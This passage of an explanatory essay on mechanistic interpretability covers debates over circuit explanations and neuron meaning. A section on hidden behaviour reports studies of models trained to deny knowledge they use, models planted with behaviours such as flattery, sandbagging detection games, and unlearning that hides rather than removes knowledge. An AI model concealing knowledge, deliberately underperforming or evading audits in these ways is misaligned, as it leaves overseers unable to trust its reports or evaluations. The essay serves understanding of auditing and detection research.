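In the lobster simulations, researchers knew the rhythm but not the circuit that produced it. Here, researchers knew every number in the network and still found multiple explanations. With nothing left to measure, they had to decide what counts as a good explanation.

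The first count probably exaggerates the problem. A circuit that works alone may not be the one the complete network uses, just as a hospital's emergency generator can run the lights but does not normally do so. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must also account for the parts it leaves out. The second count is harder to dismiss, because it already uses interventions. But "exclusive or" has only four combinations of inputs, which gives an experimenter few chances to catch a wrong explanation, whereas a language model can receive an enormous variety of prompts. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

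They also consider a less demanding answer, that researchers don't need a single explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network. That would satisfy an engineer who wants to change 1995 into 1998, but not someone who asks whether the model really adds using two paths.

### Does a single neuron have a single meaning?

Lindsey and colleagues built their imitation because they thought Haiku's own neurons were too hard to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of the field was mistaken about this. Cammarata, who had helped pioneer the study of single artificial neurons at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, returned to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that had provided much of the original evidence for superposition.

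The best-known example was a neuron that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both. If so, the neuron has a single meaning that researchers had missed. The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed almost impossible to interpret, which Cammarata blames on the network's design and poor tools. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

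Language models are a harder case. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, describes neurons that have one main function and occasionally another. One responds mostly to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

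Anthropic reached a related conclusion in November 2026, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment (summarised in Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A neuron could still mean different things on different occasions, just as the word "bank" has several meanings but usually only one in any given sentence. Interpreting an active neuron may therefore require knowing what else is going on in the network.

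Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a researcher would still have to follow many of them at once. Tigges and colleagues studied a language model that selects parts of each layer to process a given word. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in those parts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed to keep the rise in error to the same level. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many as the smallest for each word. By that measure, models become both sparser and harder to follow as they get larger.

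Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and some researchers doubt it. In the news report on the essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent measure different things and could both be right, just as someone can know most of the words in a language but have read hardly any of its books.

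### Looking for hidden behaviour

The most direct way to compare the two approaches is to plant something in a model and see which methods find it. In October 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained language models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. For example, one model wrote replies suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's sex. An AI auditor then tried to work out the secret with different tools. In most settings, the best method was to write the opening words of an answer and let the model continue. Reading the model's activations also helped, though generally less.

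Behavioural methods also did well in a larger comparison. In February 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI. They gave an AI agent tools for finding these behaviours. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that sent many different prompts and collected the answers. Some tools that had worked well alone did not improve the agent's results, because the agent also had to choose when to use them and interpret their output.

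This shouldn't be surprising, because a language model's output is text, which an auditor can read without further analysis, while a list of active features needs interpretation. The experimenters had also trained the models to show the hidden behaviour in some circumstances, so a prompt that revealed it was bound to exist. In these experiments, finding that prompt usually wasn't as hard as opening the combination lock, though it could have been.

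In December 2025 AISI published the results of a game that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging, and another team had to identify them. Neither behavioural tests nor methods that read activations were reliable. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a better score was not proof of sandbagging.

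Looking inside has a clearer advantage when a behaviour has disappeared and someone needs to know why. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous information, and a common check is to ask the model questions about it. A low score may mean that the information is gone, or that something stops the model from using it. Shone and Dunlap examined models after unlearning on cybersecurity and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Examining the models' neurons helped to explain how the knowledge was hidden. As with the two counters, different internal states produced the same outputs, and the difference could matter if the model later changed.

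Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons with other tools for detecting harmful text. Neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than a classifier, a program trained on examples that people had labelled. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as methods that need training. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training, because the auditor could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. This comparison requires access to the original model, which an outside auditor might not have.

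A developer can combine several of these methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits by people who try to make the model misbehave, on the grounds that each method has its own weaknesses.

### Is mechanistic interpretability worth pursuing?

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued that mechanistic interpretability was misguided. They thought years of work had produced little of practical value, and that a model with terabytes of weights may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They argued that people understand other complex systems at a higher level, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without following molecules. They wanted researchers to work from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons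 that correspond to something like honesty, and using those patterns to monitor and steer models.

Finding and changing such patterns requires access to activations, so this is not an argument for treating AI systems as black boxes. Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with mechanistic researchers about which level to study, the question Crick called important in his talk at Stanford.

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Neel Nanda leads, reported that sparse autoencoders, networks that extract features from a model's internal activity, were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. The team therefore gave them lower priority. Nanda later argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing was likely to show with high reliability that an advanced model was not deceiving people, but still thought interpretability useful as one safeguard among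 several and as a way to investigate strange behaviour. By the end of 2025 the team had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and preferred problems on which it could measure whether a method helped.

Defenders of the more ambitious programme expected further progress. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Cammarata had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, but became much more hopeful after studying neurons directly. If that hope is justified, some of the earlier disappointments may have come from the tools that researchers had built to replace the neurons, and Hendrycks and Hiscott were too quick to blame the complexity of the networks.

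A model's size is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever explain all of it in a few pages, but a weaker reason to doubt explanations of particular abilities. The account of how Haiku adds takes only a few sentences, and it correctly predicted what would happen to a date in a journal reference. But it doesn't explain how the same model chooses a rhyme or a diagnosis, and Lindsey and colleagues had to investigate each of those separately.
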